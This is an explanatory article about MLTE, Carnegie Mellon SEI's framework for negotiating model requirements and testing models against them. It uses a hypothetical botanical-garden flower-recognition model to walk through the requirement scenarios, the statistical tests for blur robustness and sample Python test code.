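# MLTE: the Machine Learning Test and Evaluation framework from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute

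## What MLTE is and why it was built

MLTE (Machine Learning Test and Evaluation, pronounced "melt") is an open-source process and toolset for testing machine learning models against the needs of the systems that will use them. The process is a sequence of meetings, forms and tests that a team works through while developing a model. The toolset, a Python package with a web interface, stores what the team agreed on, collects the test results and assembles a report. According to its documentation, MLTE is meant to help teams negotiate, document and evaluate the qualities of a model.

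*MLTEing Models* (Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2023) presented the idea to other researchers. Three of its six authors, Katherine Maffey, Kyle Dotterrer and Jennifer Niemann, worked at the US Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center (AI2C) in Pittsburgh. Iain Cruickshank worked at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point. Grace Lewis is a principal researcher at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), and Christian Kästner is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

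The SEI is a federally funded research and development center that the US Department of Defense sponsors and Carnegie Mellon runs under contract. It began work in early 1985. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Renewed Mission*, it is the country's only such center for software engineering, AI and cybersecurity, and the Department has renewed the contract for another five years. Army and Air Force research offices and the National Science Foundation helped pay for the 2023 paper. Even so, nothing in MLTE's basic design is specific to military models.

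### Models, systems and tests

A machine learning model is software that gets its behavior from examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. It needs other software to feed it data and act on its output. A software system with at least one machine learning model as a component is called an ML-enabled system. The model's share of the system varies a lot. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) gives examples from both ends of the range. Tax software might include a small feature that predicts audits, while a sales forecaster might be a model plus just enough code to email its predictions every day.

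Test and evaluation (T&E) involves two separate tasks, measuring how a system behaves and judging whether that behavior meets its requirements. A stopwatch reading, for example, is a measurement, but you need a requirement to judge it a pass or a fail.

Machine learning models are harder to test than ordinary software. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes a model's decision logic as essentially a black box, and argues that engineers have to test the entire system throughout its life because the model is only one part of it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *TE of AIES Guidebook* (2025) adds that small changes in input can greatly affect some models, that a model's output depends in complex ways on its training data, and that developers change these systems quickly. A tester therefore cannot safely generalize from one good result to the next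 case. The guidebook also advises involving testers early, during development.

A quality attribute is a property by which people judge a system, such as accuracy, robustness, fairness, response time or memory use. Of these, model developers routinely measure only accuracy, so MLTE was built mostly to evaluate the others.

### Accurate enough, and too slow

Maffey and colleagues briefly mention a model that meets its accuracy goal but responds too slowly for the system that uses it. Suppose a factory wants a camera to spot defective parts on a conveyor belt, and a part passes the camera every 100 milliseconds. The data scientists are given only photographs and an instruction to find the defects. They deliver a model that classifies about 98% of the test images correctly but takes 400 milliseconds per image. It can therefore check only 150 of the 600 parts that pass each minute.

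No accuracy test, however careful, would have caught this. The delay, called inference latency, depends on the model and the hardware it runs on, while the time limit depends on the belt, and nobody in this story knew both. The factory can ask for a smaller model, which may be less accurate, buy faster hardware, or slow the belt down. Any of these might be a sensible choice in the first week of the project, but after delivery they all require rework.

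Differences in vocabulary can hide the problem for longer. Nahar and colleagues found that data scientists may say "performance" when they mean accuracy, while many software engineers use it to mean response time. The two groups could agree that the factory's model performs very well when one means that it is accurate and the other that it responds quickly.

### The two studies behind the diagnosis

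The evidence that this problem is common comes largely from two interview studies. Lewis co-wrote both and Kästner co-wrote one, so some of the people who identified the problem later helped build MLTE to address it.

For *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (2021), Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya interviewed 20 practitioners between November 2019 and July 2020. All came from the SEI researchers' professional contacts and had developed or deployed models in operational use. The researchers were looking for mismatch, their term for a problem that arises because someone on the project made a wrong assumption about part of the system, and that a colleague could have prevented by sharing information. Two researchers judged each interview segment independently, and a third stepped in where they disagreed.

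They counted 140 mismatches, which they traced to 232 pieces of information that somebody had failed to pass on. The largest share, 36%, concerned the trained model. Another 16% concerned the environment in which the model would run, and 15% its task and purpose. One data scientist described a typical assignment as "Go do some data science to it." Within the trained-model category, the most common gaps were test cases and test data, at 17%, and specifications, also at 17%. The test data that software engineers did receive often gave exact expected outputs where a model needs an acceptable range, and left out faulty inputs and inputs unlike anything in the training data.

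Slowness like the factory's was a small part of the problem. Required inference time made up 14% of the environment category, or about five of the 232 missing pieces of information. Not knowing what computing resources would be available was more than twice as common. But when the researchers surveyed 31 practitioners to check their categories, all ten software engineers and 14 of the 16 data scientists rated inference time as important or very important to share. Practitioners may worry about inference time more often than it causes them trouble, or 20 interviews may have been too few to show how common the problem is.

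The researchers excluded problems internal to one team and problems that sharing information could not have solved, such as a shortage of training data. All 140 mismatches are therefore communication failures by definition, and the count can't be used to estimate what fraction of failed projects fail for that reason. The survey is also a weak check on the interview findings, because 15 of its 31 respondents had been interviewees and the rest came through them. Lewis and colleagues note that data scientists dominate both samples and that operations staff are scarce.

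Nahar and colleagues ran a larger study, interviewing 45 people from 28 organizations, only six of them big technology companies. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes. They compared the results with 61 relevant papers and sent a full draft to the interviewees. Ten replied, and all generally agreed with it. They found that problems were concentrated at three points where teams have to work together: requirements, training data, and the integration of the model into the product.

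Thirteen of the organizations built the model first and then designed a product around it, so the model team had little way of knowing what the product would need. Another 13 started from the product, but often didn't translate its requirements into clear requirements for the model. The requirements that model teams did receive were nearly always about accuracy or about data security and privacy. Only three participants reported a latency requirement, and one of them also had a memory limit. Two had received fairness requirements.

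Testing followed the same pattern. Model teams that had no requirements for latency, memory use or fairness usually did not feel responsible for testing them. Many assumed their job ended when they delivered a model with a good accuracy score. In several organizations the product team had no plan for testing the complete system either, and tested it ad hoc or not at all. MLTE addresses this gap most directly, and the evidence for the gap seems to me undisputed, since nothing in either study contradicts it.

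The most common complaint in those interviews, however, was that training data was scarce, poor in quality, and supplied by people the model team could not easily reach. The sample also underrepresents developers on government-related projects, who declined interviews more often than others did. This gap matters because Army developers helped write MLTE. The mismatch study partly fills it, because its interviewees included people from defense and the rest of government.

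### Three problems, and the tools of 2023

Maffey and colleagues drew on both studies and named three problems: poor communication, missing documentation, and tests not tied to requirements. The factory has all three. Nobody told the data scientists how fast the belt moves or wrote the speed down as a requirement for the model, so no test compared 400 milliseconds with 100.

The last of these can remain even after a team fixes the other two. Once a requirement is written down, someone still has to choose a metric, write code to measure it, and keep the result as evidence. Standard machine learning libraries make this easy for accuracy on held-out data, but the paper argues that it still took much manual work for most other properties.

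Several tools already covered parts of this ground, and the paper explains why its authors thought them insufficient:

- Model cards are short documents that describe a trained model and report how well it does. They document the model, and leave out the requirements it had to fulfill and the process by which a team evaluated it.
- MLflow is a program for recording experiments, so that developers can see which settings produced which scores. It does not capture the connection between a score and what the system needs. A developer could log the 400 milliseconds faithfully, and the run would still look like a success to anyone who had never seen the belt.
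- The ML Test Score is a rubric for rating how ready a model is for production, and it goes far beyond accuracy. Maffey and colleagues call it useful, but object that it does not associate its evidence with a project's own requirements.
- Deepchecks is a library of ready-made checks that developers can run on a model's predictions. The paper makes the same objection to it, and adds that neither it nor the ML Test Score combines working code with enough flexibility to suit any project.

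These judgments run to a sentence or two per tool, and the paper reports no trial of any tool against MLTE. They describe the tools as of early 2023, and software of this kind changes quickly, so a team choosing today would want to check current versions before accepting the comparison.

MLTE adds a process for tracing a model's evaluation back to its requirements. Stakeholders, meaning anyone whose needs shape the model, agree on requirements and record them on a form called the Negotiation Card. Developers then write tests with explicit passing conditions, and the final report presents the results alongside the requirements. Older workflows such as CRISP-DM, a standard process for data mining projects, already treat requirements as an input and evaluation as a step. Maffey and colleagues claim that MLTE is new because it starts evaluation at the beginning of a project and supplies software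 to support it throughout. In 2023, MLTE was still a proposal with a prototype, and they had not yet evaluated it with practitioners.

### From student project to version 2.7.0

In his blog post *Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE)*, Dotterrer recalls that he started MLTE with classmates and colleagues during his time at Carnegie Mellon and later as a data engineer at the Army's center. They wanted to bring some of the rigor of traditional software engineering to machine learning. The team presented the MLTE paper at the International Conference on Software Engineering in Melbourne on 17 May 2023 (ICSE, 2023). A Python package was already available by then.

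The SEI announced the release of MLTE on 17 October 2024 in *New SEI Tool Enhances Machine Learning Model Test and Evaluation* (2024). In the announcement, Lewis said that many models fail in production "because they are not tested properly", and that the delays are worst when a team has to collect new data and retrain. The announcement gives no figures for either claim. By then, MLTE incorporated TEC, an earlier SEI program that grew out of the mismatch study and detects conflicting expectations among the teams on a project. Lewis (2024) reports in *Integrated T&E of ML Capabilities to Improve Mission-Readiness of ML Models* that AI2C was using MLTE in its own model development.

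Development has been steady since. Version 2.0.0 was released on the Python Package Index, the public repository from which programmers install Python software, on 2 May 2025, and five more releases had followed by 13 February 2026, when version 2.5.0 came out (PyPI, 2026). The package's page on the index, PyPI's *MLTE*, now lists version 2.7.0. Since the 2023 paper, the package's name on the index has changed from "mlte-python" to "mlte", and the early testing phase that the paper calls Internal Model Testing is now Initial Model Testing.

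## Agreeing on requirements for a flower-recognition model

For guidance on writing requirements, MLTE's documentation recommends *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation* (2024), by Rachel Brower-Sinning and three SEI colleagues. The paper uses the example of a hypothetical botanical garden that wants an app to name the flowers its visitors photograph. The model has to run on the small, inexpensive devices that the garden lends visitors for taking the pictures. At first, the garden might ask only for a model that recognizes its flowers and copes with blurry photos. A data scientist can't test this request yet, because nobody has said how blurry the photos are or how often the model may be wrong.

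### Who negotiates, and when

The guide in MLTE's documentation recommends inviting the system's owners, software engineers, data scientists and anyone else on the project to the meeting. For the garden, this would mean the manager who pays for the app, the engineers who write it, the data scientists who train the model, and probably the staff who hand out the devices and hear the complaints. A facilitator studies the Negotiation Card before the meeting and can look through the Test Catalog for examples of requirements.

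The original 2023 design had two fixed negotiations. In the first, developers and their customers agreed on an accuracy goal and how to measure it. The developers then trained and tested the model until it beat a baseline. Everyone met again only after that, to discuss robustness, fairness and the resources needed to run the model. Maffey and colleagues separated the negotiations because performance goals tend to shift while developers are still exploring what a model can do. But the delay is risky because the garden's data scientists could spend weeks on a model and then learn that it doesn't fit in the devices' memory.

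The opening conversation in MLTE now covers more, including the deployment environment and the available data, and negotiation is continuous. The team still holds or updates a negotiation before System Dependent Model Testing (SDMT), the phase that checks the model against the system's requirements. It also negotiates again when information is missing, expectations are unrealistic, or the model fails a test. Lewis lists unrealistic expectations among the model developers' complaints in her 2024 slides. For example, the garden's manager might expect the app to tell apart every variety of rose, and the data scientists might discover a month later that their training photos don't show the differences. The manager could then pay for more photos or accept an app that labels every variety "rose".

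The danger of renegotiating after a failed test is that the team may lower the requirement to whatever the model happens to achieve. Sometimes that is the right decision, since the original number may have been a guess. MLTE can store the name of the user who created or edited a record, which helps a later reader find out whom to ask about a change but doesn't show whether the change was a good idea.

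### What goes on the card

The Negotiation Card has four parts: system, data, model, and system requirements. A team fills in as much as it can, then begins development even if gaps remain.

The system part starts with goals. Each goal has at least one metric, a measurement the team will use to judge success, and each metric has a baseline for comparison. The documentation's example is a system that picks out recordings of a particular person's voice. The metric is accuracy, the target is above 90%, and the baseline is the roughly 60% that humans achieve when matching voices. A model that scores 75% would fall short of what the system needs but beat the baseline, which helps the team judge whether the model is worth pursuing.

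A baseline is only useful if it comes from a comparable task. If the humans who scored 60% heard clear recordings, their score is a poor baseline for a model that will process calls from bad phone lines. Accuracy can also mislead when the thing to be found is rare. If one recording in a hundred contains the right voice, a model that never flags anything is 99% accurate. The card partly addresses this with separate fields for the risks of false positives and false negatives. In the voice example, false positives make extra work for analysts, while false negatives could hide information that an investigation needs. For the garden, a wrong name on a tulip does little harm, but the risk would be much greater if visitors used the app to decide which berries to eat. The card also has a field for who will use the results and how, so the manager should raise this possibility there.

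The data part lists each dataset's source, who may use it and how, the meaning of each field, and the share of examples under each label. The garden's team would notice here if 70% of its photos were roses. Another field describes how people labeled the data, and its sample answer is "Hand labeled by a single domain expert". A project with many labelers would need more detailed instructions than fit in that field. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) combines ideas from the card with other requirements methods to meet that need.

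The model part covers the computers available for training, the format of the model's inputs and outputs, and the platform on which it will run. The platform matters most for the garden. The card has separate processor, memory and storage fields for development and production, so the engineers can record a limit of 512 MB before anyone trains a model that needs 4 GB. In the final part of the card, system requirements, such facts become conditions that a model can pass or fail.

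### From "cope with blurry photos" to a test

Each requirement in MLTE is a quality attribute scenario, a format that software architects already used for other kinds of software. A scenario has six parts. The stimulus is what arrives at the system, and the source is whatever sent it. The environment is the conditions at the time, such as normal operation or overload. The artifact is the part of the system under examination. The response is what that part should do, and the response measure is how to judge whether it did so well enough.

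For the blurry photos, the team can start with the stimulus, narrowing "blurry photos" to a blurry picture taken at the garden, which excludes blurry pictures of other things. The source is the flower app, because the model receives pictures from the app and not directly from the visitor. The environment is normal operation, so the team is treating blur as an everyday event. The artifact is the model, and the response is to identify the flower correctly.

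The stakeholders still have to decide on the response measure. They could require a fixed accuracy on blurry photos, or allow a small drop from the accuracy on sharp ones. The documentation's version allows no drop. In the full scenario, the flower app sends the model a blurry picture taken at the garden during normal operations, and the model identifies flowers correctly at the same rate as in sharp pictures.

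Each part then helps a developer to design the test:

| Part of the scenario | Entry for blurry photos | What it settles for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The flower app | Data: pictures in the form the app sends |
| Stimulus | A blurry picture taken at the garden | Data: blurred flower photos, with sharp ones for comparison |
| Environment | Normal operations | Context: ordinary use of the app |
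| Artifact | The model | Context: the component to test |
| Response | Correct identification | Measurement: the share of flowers identified correctly |
| Response measure | The same rate as for sharp pictures | Passing condition: no loss of accuracy from blur |

The card has no field for the artifact, and the sample sentences begin with the model. The software assembles the full sentence as the user fills in the fields, so everyone at the meeting can read the requirement and object to it.

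The scenario doesn't specify how much blur to test, even though a photo can be so blurred that no botanist could name the flower. It also leaves the developer to find a statistical rule for deciding when two rates count as the same. The format makes these questions easier to see, but people who know the garden have to answer them.

### Five requirements that compete

The garden has four more requirements:

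- The model must identify flowers correctly at least 90% of the time in every section of the garden. MLTE files this under fairness.
- It must cope with a lost color channel. A digital photo combines red, green and blue channels, and a faulty device may drop one of them. The model must do as well on these pictures as on complete ones.
- It must run on the loaned devices, using no more than 30% of the processor, 512 MB of memory and 128 GB of disk space.
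- It must return a heat map with each answer, marking the parts of the picture that most influenced the identification, so that visitors can learn what distinguishes the flower.

The documentation's sample card has a looser version of the device requirement. It mentions the memory and disk sizes, but the model passes if it runs without errors caused by unavailable resources. The explicit limits are easier to test, but they can be set too high. If a device has only 512 MB of memory, the model has to share it with the operating system and the app, so a model that uses 500 MB would meet a 512 MB limit but probably crash.

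These requirements can conflict. A larger model may handle blur and missing colors better, but it uses more memory. Heat maps take extra computation, and some methods run the model many times for a single picture, which makes the 30% processor limit harder to meet.

The 90% rule can also conflict with the model's average accuracy. For example, 80% of visitors' photos might come from the rose garden and 20% from the alpine section. One model is right 97% of the time on roses and 82% on alpine flowers, for an average of 94%. Another scores 92% and 91%, for an average of 91.8%. The rule excludes the first model even though its average is higher. The manager may be happy with that, since the first model would serve visitors to the alpine section noticeably worse, but somebody should explain the loss in average accuracy before the choice is final.

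Improving a model on sharp photos can make it fail the blur requirement. A model that identifies 92% of both sharp and blurry photos passes. If the data scientists raise its accuracy on sharp photos to 96% while its accuracy on blurry ones stays at 92%, it may fail, although no visitor is worse off. The stakeholders could avoid this by setting a minimum for blurry photos, say 90%, instead of requiring equal accuracy on both.

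The card has no field for ranking requirements, so when the model can't satisfy all of them, they have to settle priorities by talking. It would make sense to start with what they can't change. If the garden has already bought the devices, the memory limit is fixed and the model has to shrink. The heat map is more flexible, because the app could compute one only when a visitor asks for it, or the garden could drop it. But if the teaching staff regard the heat map as the whole point of the app, better devices may be worth the money. The data scientists can estimate how each option would affect accuracy, but they shouldn't make this decision alone, because it concerns the garden's budget and purpose.

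### The requirement nobody raises

MLTE's main weakness is that a requirement nobody raises never reaches the card, so nobody tests it. For example, none of the garden's five requirements limits how long a visitor waits for an answer. A model that used 20% of the processor and took 40 seconds per photo could pass every test and still be too slow for visitors, just as the factory's accurate model was too slow for its conveyor belt. The list is only an example in a short paper and doesn't have to be complete, but the paper's authors specialize in this problem, and a busy project team could easily leave out more.

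MLTE helps with requirements most directly by prompting the user with a built-in list of quality attributes to choose from when writing a scenario. To build the list, Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues collected 163 attributes from three international standards and two earlier studies, merged the duplicates, and kept those that a developer can test on the model and its data pipeline (*Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, 2026). They ended up with 30 attributes in seven categories. One of the attributes, time behavior, covers response time.

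Their survey of 22 practitioners suggests that such a list could help because people care about more qualities than they think of unaided. The participants gave 128 answers when asked, without prompting, what they test or ought to test. About 19% concerned accuracy, about 6% latency, and most other qualities came up only once or twice. When they saw the full list, they rated many of its attributes as important, with robustness and deployability in the top five. The ratings probably overstate what a team would add to its card, since calling something important in a survey is easier than writing a requirement and paying for the test.

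Although their survey participants often mentioned scalability, Lewis and colleagues left it off the list because they consider it a property of the whole system. They also left out data quality, which they reserved for a separate list that they have not yet developed.

A team can ignore the prompts, because in the code that defines the card, the list of system requirements starts out empty and the text fields are optional. A validation routine catches misspelled quality attributes by checking that any attribute named in a requirement is on the approved list, but it skips the check if the field is blank. Making the fields compulsory might not help much, since people in a hurry would fill them with "n/a".

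The usefulness of a general prompt such as "robustness" also depends on what the people present know. It might lead the garden's team to think of blur, rain or poor light, but they would think of the lost color channel only if someone knew that the devices had this fault. Inviting the employee who repairs the devices may help more here than a longer list of attributes.

Repeated negotiation gives people more chances to remember a requirement they forgot. They may also notice more once they have a working model to try. A manager who waits 40 seconds for it to identify a daisy, for example, will probably mention the delay. But one of the usual reasons to reopen negotiation is a failed test, and a forgotten requirement has no test. If nobody tries the model on a real device before delivery, people can overlook the same requirement again at the second meeting.

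The Test Catalog also helps, by showing what other teams thought of. MLTE's *Creating a new Demo* includes a sample entry in which the software must log an error when it receives data unlike its training data. The garden's five requirements don't cover this, and visitors will surely photograph a dog or a weed eventually. According to Lewis and colleagues, the catalog supplied with MLTE has at least one example for every attribute on their list. The documentation describes this catalog as "simply for reference", and organizations are expected to build their own. An organization's first project therefore benefits least from colleagues' experience, and a kind of failure that no team has seen before won't be in any catalog.

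A team could also check how widely its requirements are spread. *QUARE* (2026), a paper on AI agents that negotiate requirements with one another, measures whether the resulting requirements cover several kinds of quality or cluster around a few. Counting requirements can miss a gap, since a long list of safety requirements may contain nothing on sustainability. The garden's five requirements fall into three of Lewis and colleagues' seven categories. Blur, the lost channel and the device limits belong to continued operation, the 90% rule to responsible AI, and the heat map to confidence in the model's output. None of the five covers privacy or retraining, though visitors' photos may show other visitors and the garden will presumably plant new flowers.

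Some of these gaps may be sensible choices. But the card has no dedicated place to record that the team considered privacy and decided against a requirement, so a deliberate omission looks the same as an oversight. The facilitator could easily fix this by going through all 30 attributes at the meeting and writing a reason beside each one the team leaves out. Lewis and colleagues still plan to study how people use the list inside MLTE, and until they do, it's hard to say how many forgotten requirements the list helps teams catch.

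## Testing the flower model and recording the evidence

With five requirements on the card, the garden's data scientists can train a first model and test it. They start with Initial Model Testing (IMT), which checks the model against a baseline, and then move to System Dependent Model Testing (SDMT). According to the guide in MLTE's documentation, both phases work the same way and differ mainly in the number of tests, with a handful in IMT and many more in SDMT.

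### Beating the baseline, then meeting the requirements

Suppose the garden's volunteers can name 75% of the flowers in a set of visitors' photos, and the team adopts this as its baseline. The first model identifies only 68%, so it fails IMT. Under MLTE's process, the team checks whether anything on the Negotiation Card needs to change before retraining. The data scientists notice on the card that 70% of their training photos are roses. They collect photos of other flowers and retrain the model, which then identifies 84%.

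That is enough to leave IMT, although the stakeholders want 90%. The documentation is a little inconsistent about when to leave. According to the process description, the model should exceed baselines, but according to the guide, teams should repeat IMT until performance exceeds "their specified thresholds". A team that took these thresholds to be the final requirements could spend months improving accuracy before learning that the model is too big for the devices. Under the process description, a team can also move on early if it needs more tests to check an assumption. Trying even a mediocre model on one of the garden's devices would be a good reason to do so.

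For SDMT, the team updates the card and writes at least one Test Case for each of the five requirements. Suppose the model reaches 92% in every section of the garden but needs 700 MB of memory, and the limit is 512 MB. The stakeholders then negotiate again, asking whether the requirement is realistic, whether the data scientists should experiment further, and whether the result reveals missing requirements or tests. The garden has already bought its devices, so the data scientists have to shrink the model. Shrinking a model can make it less accurate, so they also have to repeat the tests it had already passed.

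If the team tests every new version on the same photos, it gradually tunes the model to those photos, and after enough attempts a version may pass by luck. Teams usually prevent this by setting some photos aside and using them only in the final round.

Once the stakeholders are satisfied, MLTE's documentation describes the model as production-ready, meaning that it meets the requirements they defined.

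### How much accuracy may blur cost?

The blur requirement still needs a statistical rule for comparing the two rates. Brower-Sinning and colleagues propose testing three levels of blur with the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to be higher than those in another. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if blur made no difference. They treat a p-value of 0.05 or less as a loss of accuracy, which means the model fails.

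A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that the two rates are equal. The team may have tested too few photos to detect a difference. The p-values below are illustrative and do not come from the paper. They use the two-proportion z-test, which gives almost the same answer as the rank-sum test when each photo is scored as right or wrong.

| Accuracy on sharp photos | Accuracy on blurred photos | Photos in each group | Approximate p-value | Outcome |
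|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 50 | 0.16 | Pass |
| 90% | 80% | 500 | 0.00001 | Fail |
| 90% | 89% | 10,000 | 0.02 | Fail |

The model handles blur equally badly in the first two rows, and it passes only because the team tested less. In the last row, a team that tested very thoroughly fails a model over a single percentage point that no visitor would notice. The rule gives developers a reason to keep their test sets small.

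Using three levels of blur also makes a false failure more likely, though this is a smaller problem. A model that is unaffected by blur still has about a 5% chance of failing each comparison, so its chance of failing at least one of the three can be as high as 15%.

The rank-sum test also assumes that the two groups of photos are unrelated. But the easiest way to get blurred photos is to blur a copy of each sharp one with software. Some flowers are hard to identify in both versions, and a test that ignores the pairing treats this shared difficulty as noise. If the model correctly identifies the flower in 180 of 200 sharp photos and 170 of their blurred copies, comparing them as unrelated groups gives a p-value of about 0.13, so the model passes.

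McNemar's test, the standard choice for paired right-or-wrong answers, compares each photo with its own blurred copy. For example, the model might recognize 12 of the flowers only in the sharp version and 2 only in the blurred one. If blur made no difference, those 14 changes should split roughly evenly, and the chance of a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 2 would be about 1.3%. The model therefore fails this test, although it passed the unpaired test on the same photos.

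Even a paired test can miss a real loss if the sample is small. It would be better to require the team to show that the loss is small. For example, the stakeholders could agree that blur may lower accuracy by at most three percentage points, and that the test must establish this with 95% confidence. The developer would then estimate the loss from the paired photos, calculate how large it could plausibly be, and check whether that upper limit is within three points.

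With 1,000 pairs, blur might make the model get 20 flowers wrong that it had identified correctly and 10 right that it had missed. The estimated loss is one percentage point and the upper limit is about 1.9 points, so the model passes. With 100 pairs and the same proportions, the estimated loss is still one point, but the upper limit is about 3.8 points, so the model fails until the team tests more photos.

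The three-point loss is only an example, and the garden's manager might accept a larger one for the heaviest blur. If the garden prefers a minimum accuracy for blurry photos, it should require the same confidence. In either case, some of the photos should come from visitors, since blur from shaky hands may differ from blur added with an image editor.

### The blur requirement in code

When someone saves the Negotiation Card, MLTE generates an ID for each scenario. The developer copies the blur scenario's ID into a Test Case, together with the way to measure the loss and the passing condition. In outline, using the names in the current documentation and leaving out the import lines, the code looks like this:

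```python
set_context("flower-model", "1.0")
set_store("fs://store")

blur_test = TestCase(
    identifier="moderate-blur",
    goal="Blur costs at most 3 points of accuracy",
    quality_scenarios=["ID-FROM-CARD"],
    measurement=ExternalMeasurement(
        output_evidence_type=Real,
        function=lowest_plausible_change,
    ),
    validator=Real.greater_or_equal_to(-0.03),
)
suite = TestSuite(test_cases=[blur_test])
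suite.save(force=True, parents=True)

evidence = blur_test.measure(sharp_answers, blurred_answers)
evidence.save(force=True)

test_results = TestSuiteValidator().load_and_validate()
test_results.save(force=True)
```

The first two lines name the model and its version and choose a folder for the records. By default, MLTE's server keeps everything in temporary memory and loses it on shutdown. A team can instead use a folder, a database or another MLTE server.

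The developer writes the function `lowest_plausible_change`. It takes the right and wrong answers for each pair of photos and returns the worst change in accuracy that is plausible given the data. For the 1,000 pairs above, it would return about -0.019. MLTE wraps this number as evidence and stores it under the name of the Test Case. The validator then checks whether the number is at least -0.03, and since it is, the result is a success.

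The guide's example passes the scenario's ID as `qas_list`, but the class in MLTE's *test_case* expects `quality_scenarios`, so copying the example would produce an error. MLTE still uses the older name, `qas_list`, in its stored form of the Test Case.

When the developer saves the suite, the code in MLTE's *test_suite* looks for the scenario IDs on the model's Negotiation Cards and stops with an error if a Test Case refers only to scenarios that don't exist. A Test Case that lists several IDs needs only one valid ID, and a Test Case that lists none passes automatically. More importantly, the code doesn't check that every requirement has a test. If the garden's card had five requirements and the suite tested only four, the suite would still save, so someone has to compare the two lists by hand.

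An MLTE validator can return Success, Failure or Info. Success and Failure come with a message and the measured value. Info comes with only a message and is meant for requirements that a program can't judge. The garden might use it for the heat maps, since a botanist has to decide whether they highlight the right parts of a flower. An Info result is not a pass, so anyone reading the results should check whether the botanist has reviewed the heat maps.

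Finally, the developer generates a report, which combines the results with parts of the Negotiation Card and any comments the team adds. The manager can read it in the web interface and see the outcome of the blur test next to the requirement it came from. However, the stored evidence in this example is a single number. To check that number, a colleague would need the photos, the model's outputs and the function that compared them, so the team should keep those too.

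### When a test has no evidence

A developer can write a Test Case before deciding how to measure it, then easily forget to return to it. Suppose the garden's team has evidence for four requirements but never ran the blur test. MLTE's *test_suite_validator* checks that every Test Case has evidence before it evaluates any of them. If it finds none for blur, it stops with an error that names the missing test, and the team gets no results, even for the four tests it ran. Only Test Cases with an Info validator need no evidence.

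This strictness seems right. If the software produced four passes and left out the fifth test, a busy manager could think the model had passed every test. But a developer in a hurry can still make the error go away by deleting the blur test from the suite or replacing its validator with an Info message about checking blur later.

### Running the tests again

The data scientists don't have to write new tests when they shrink the model to fit the devices, because MLTE attaches the Test Suite to the model rather than to one version of it. The function `run_measurements` runs the stored measurements again on inputs the developer supplies for each test, in this case the new model's answers on the sharp and blurred photos. MLTE's documentation calls this support for regression testing, which checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work.

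The function runs only the tests for which the developer supplies inputs, and it skips the others without a warning. The team may not notice a skipped test if it reuses a version name. MLTE saves records under a *context*, which consists of a model name and a version name, and both can be any text. If the team calls the smaller model version 1.1 and forgets the blur test, MLTE finds no blur evidence under that name, and validation stops with an error. But if the team keeps the name 1.0, the old blur evidence is still there, and the smaller model passes based on measurements of the larger one. A team should therefore give every retrained model a new version name, even if the change seems trivial.

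The team should also watch for changes to the tests themselves. Someone might loosen the limit from three points to ten between versions. MLTE helps by saving each validator's threshold and the text of its condition for auditing. But developers shouldn't rely on the built-in comparison of two Test Suites, because the published code currently treats suites as equal if they have the same identifier and the same number of Test Cases, even if their limits differ.

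MLTE also saves the condition as executable code so that it can apply the same rule after reloading the suite. Loading code from a stranger is risky, so teams should only open suites from people they trust.

The Test Catalog makes tests available to other projects. Developers can search it by quality attribute, adapt the tests they find, and contribute their own. MLTE starts with a read-only sample catalog and a local one, and an organization can connect more, perhaps one for each department. Entries are only examples, so developers still have to choose the data and the limit for their own project. Copying tests can also spread mistakes. If the garden's team contributed a blur test that treats p > 0.05 as proof of equality, another team might use the same rule to approve a model that reads X-rays. The maintainers of a shared catalog should have a statistician review its entries.

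### From the 2023 prototype to version 2

Maffey and colleagues used different names for several of these records in their 2023 paper. In the prototype they described, a developer wrote a specification, or Spec, listing the properties a model should have, such as "TaskEfficacy" or "TrainingComputeCost". The developer then ran measurements to produce results and used validators to compare them with acceptable values.

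| 2023 prototype | Current software | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Spec | Test Suite | A list of properties became a list of tests |
| Property | Quality attribute, made specific in a scenario and a Test Case | The requirement now describes a situation and a passing condition |
| Result of a measurement | Evidence | The new name separates the measured value from the judgment |
| Result of a validator | Result | The name stayed the same |

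The change from properties to scenarios matters most, because a property such as "TaskEfficacy" calls for measuring how well the model works without specifying which photos to test it on or how well it must perform. The new names also remove an ambiguity in the 2023 paper, which used "result" for both a measured value and the judgment about it.

Version 2.0.0 added much of what the blur test relies on. The SEI's announcement of 28 May 2025, *Updated Machine Learning Test and Evaluation Tool and Process Adds Major Features*, describes links from scenarios to tests, independent validators, and measurements that a team can execute again. The links let a reader trace a result back to its scenario. Independent validators let a developer write any condition that comes out true or false, so the garden isn't limited to a fixed set of comparisons. The team can also rerun its measurements each time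 it changes the model, instead of rebuilding its tests by hand.

### Testing a language model

The examples in MLTE's main guide all involve conventional models with outputs that are easy to score, not language models. However, the code above doesn't depend on photos. A measurement can be any function that returns a value MLTE can store, so a developer could write one that sends questions to a language model and scores the answers.

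Suppose the garden adds a chatbot that answers visitors' questions about its plants. One requirement might be that it never describes a poisonous plant as safe to eat. The developer could write 300 questions about the garden's poisonous plants, send them to the chatbot, and count the dangerous answers. That count would be the evidence, and the validator would pass only if it were zero.

Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that the chatbot is safe. If it gives no dangerous answers to 300 independent questions, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, which might be too high if thousands of visitors use it. Rewording 30 questions ten times each would give weaker evidence, because a chatbot that understands one version will probably understand the others. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so the developer should ask each question more than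 once.

Scoring is also harder than for photos, because a flower's name is either right or wrong but an answer such as "some people cook the young leaves" needs judgment. The garden could ask a botanist to read every answer, which is slow, or use a second language model as a grader, which is fast but makes mistakes. A sensible compromise is to have the botanist check a sample of the grader's decisions, especially the answers it marked as safe.

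If the garden rents the chatbot from an outside company, the company may update the model without changing its name. The garden's records would then contain passing evidence for a model that visitors no longer use. The team would have to repeat the test on a schedule and include the date of each run in the version name to know which chatbot the evidence came from.

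## MLTE in the Army and in defense acquisition

The Army has used MLTE on real models. In her August 2024 slides, Lewis names the Army's AI2C as a co-developer and user of MLTE, and calls the center's feedback and results very positive. She doesn't say which models the center tested or what improved.

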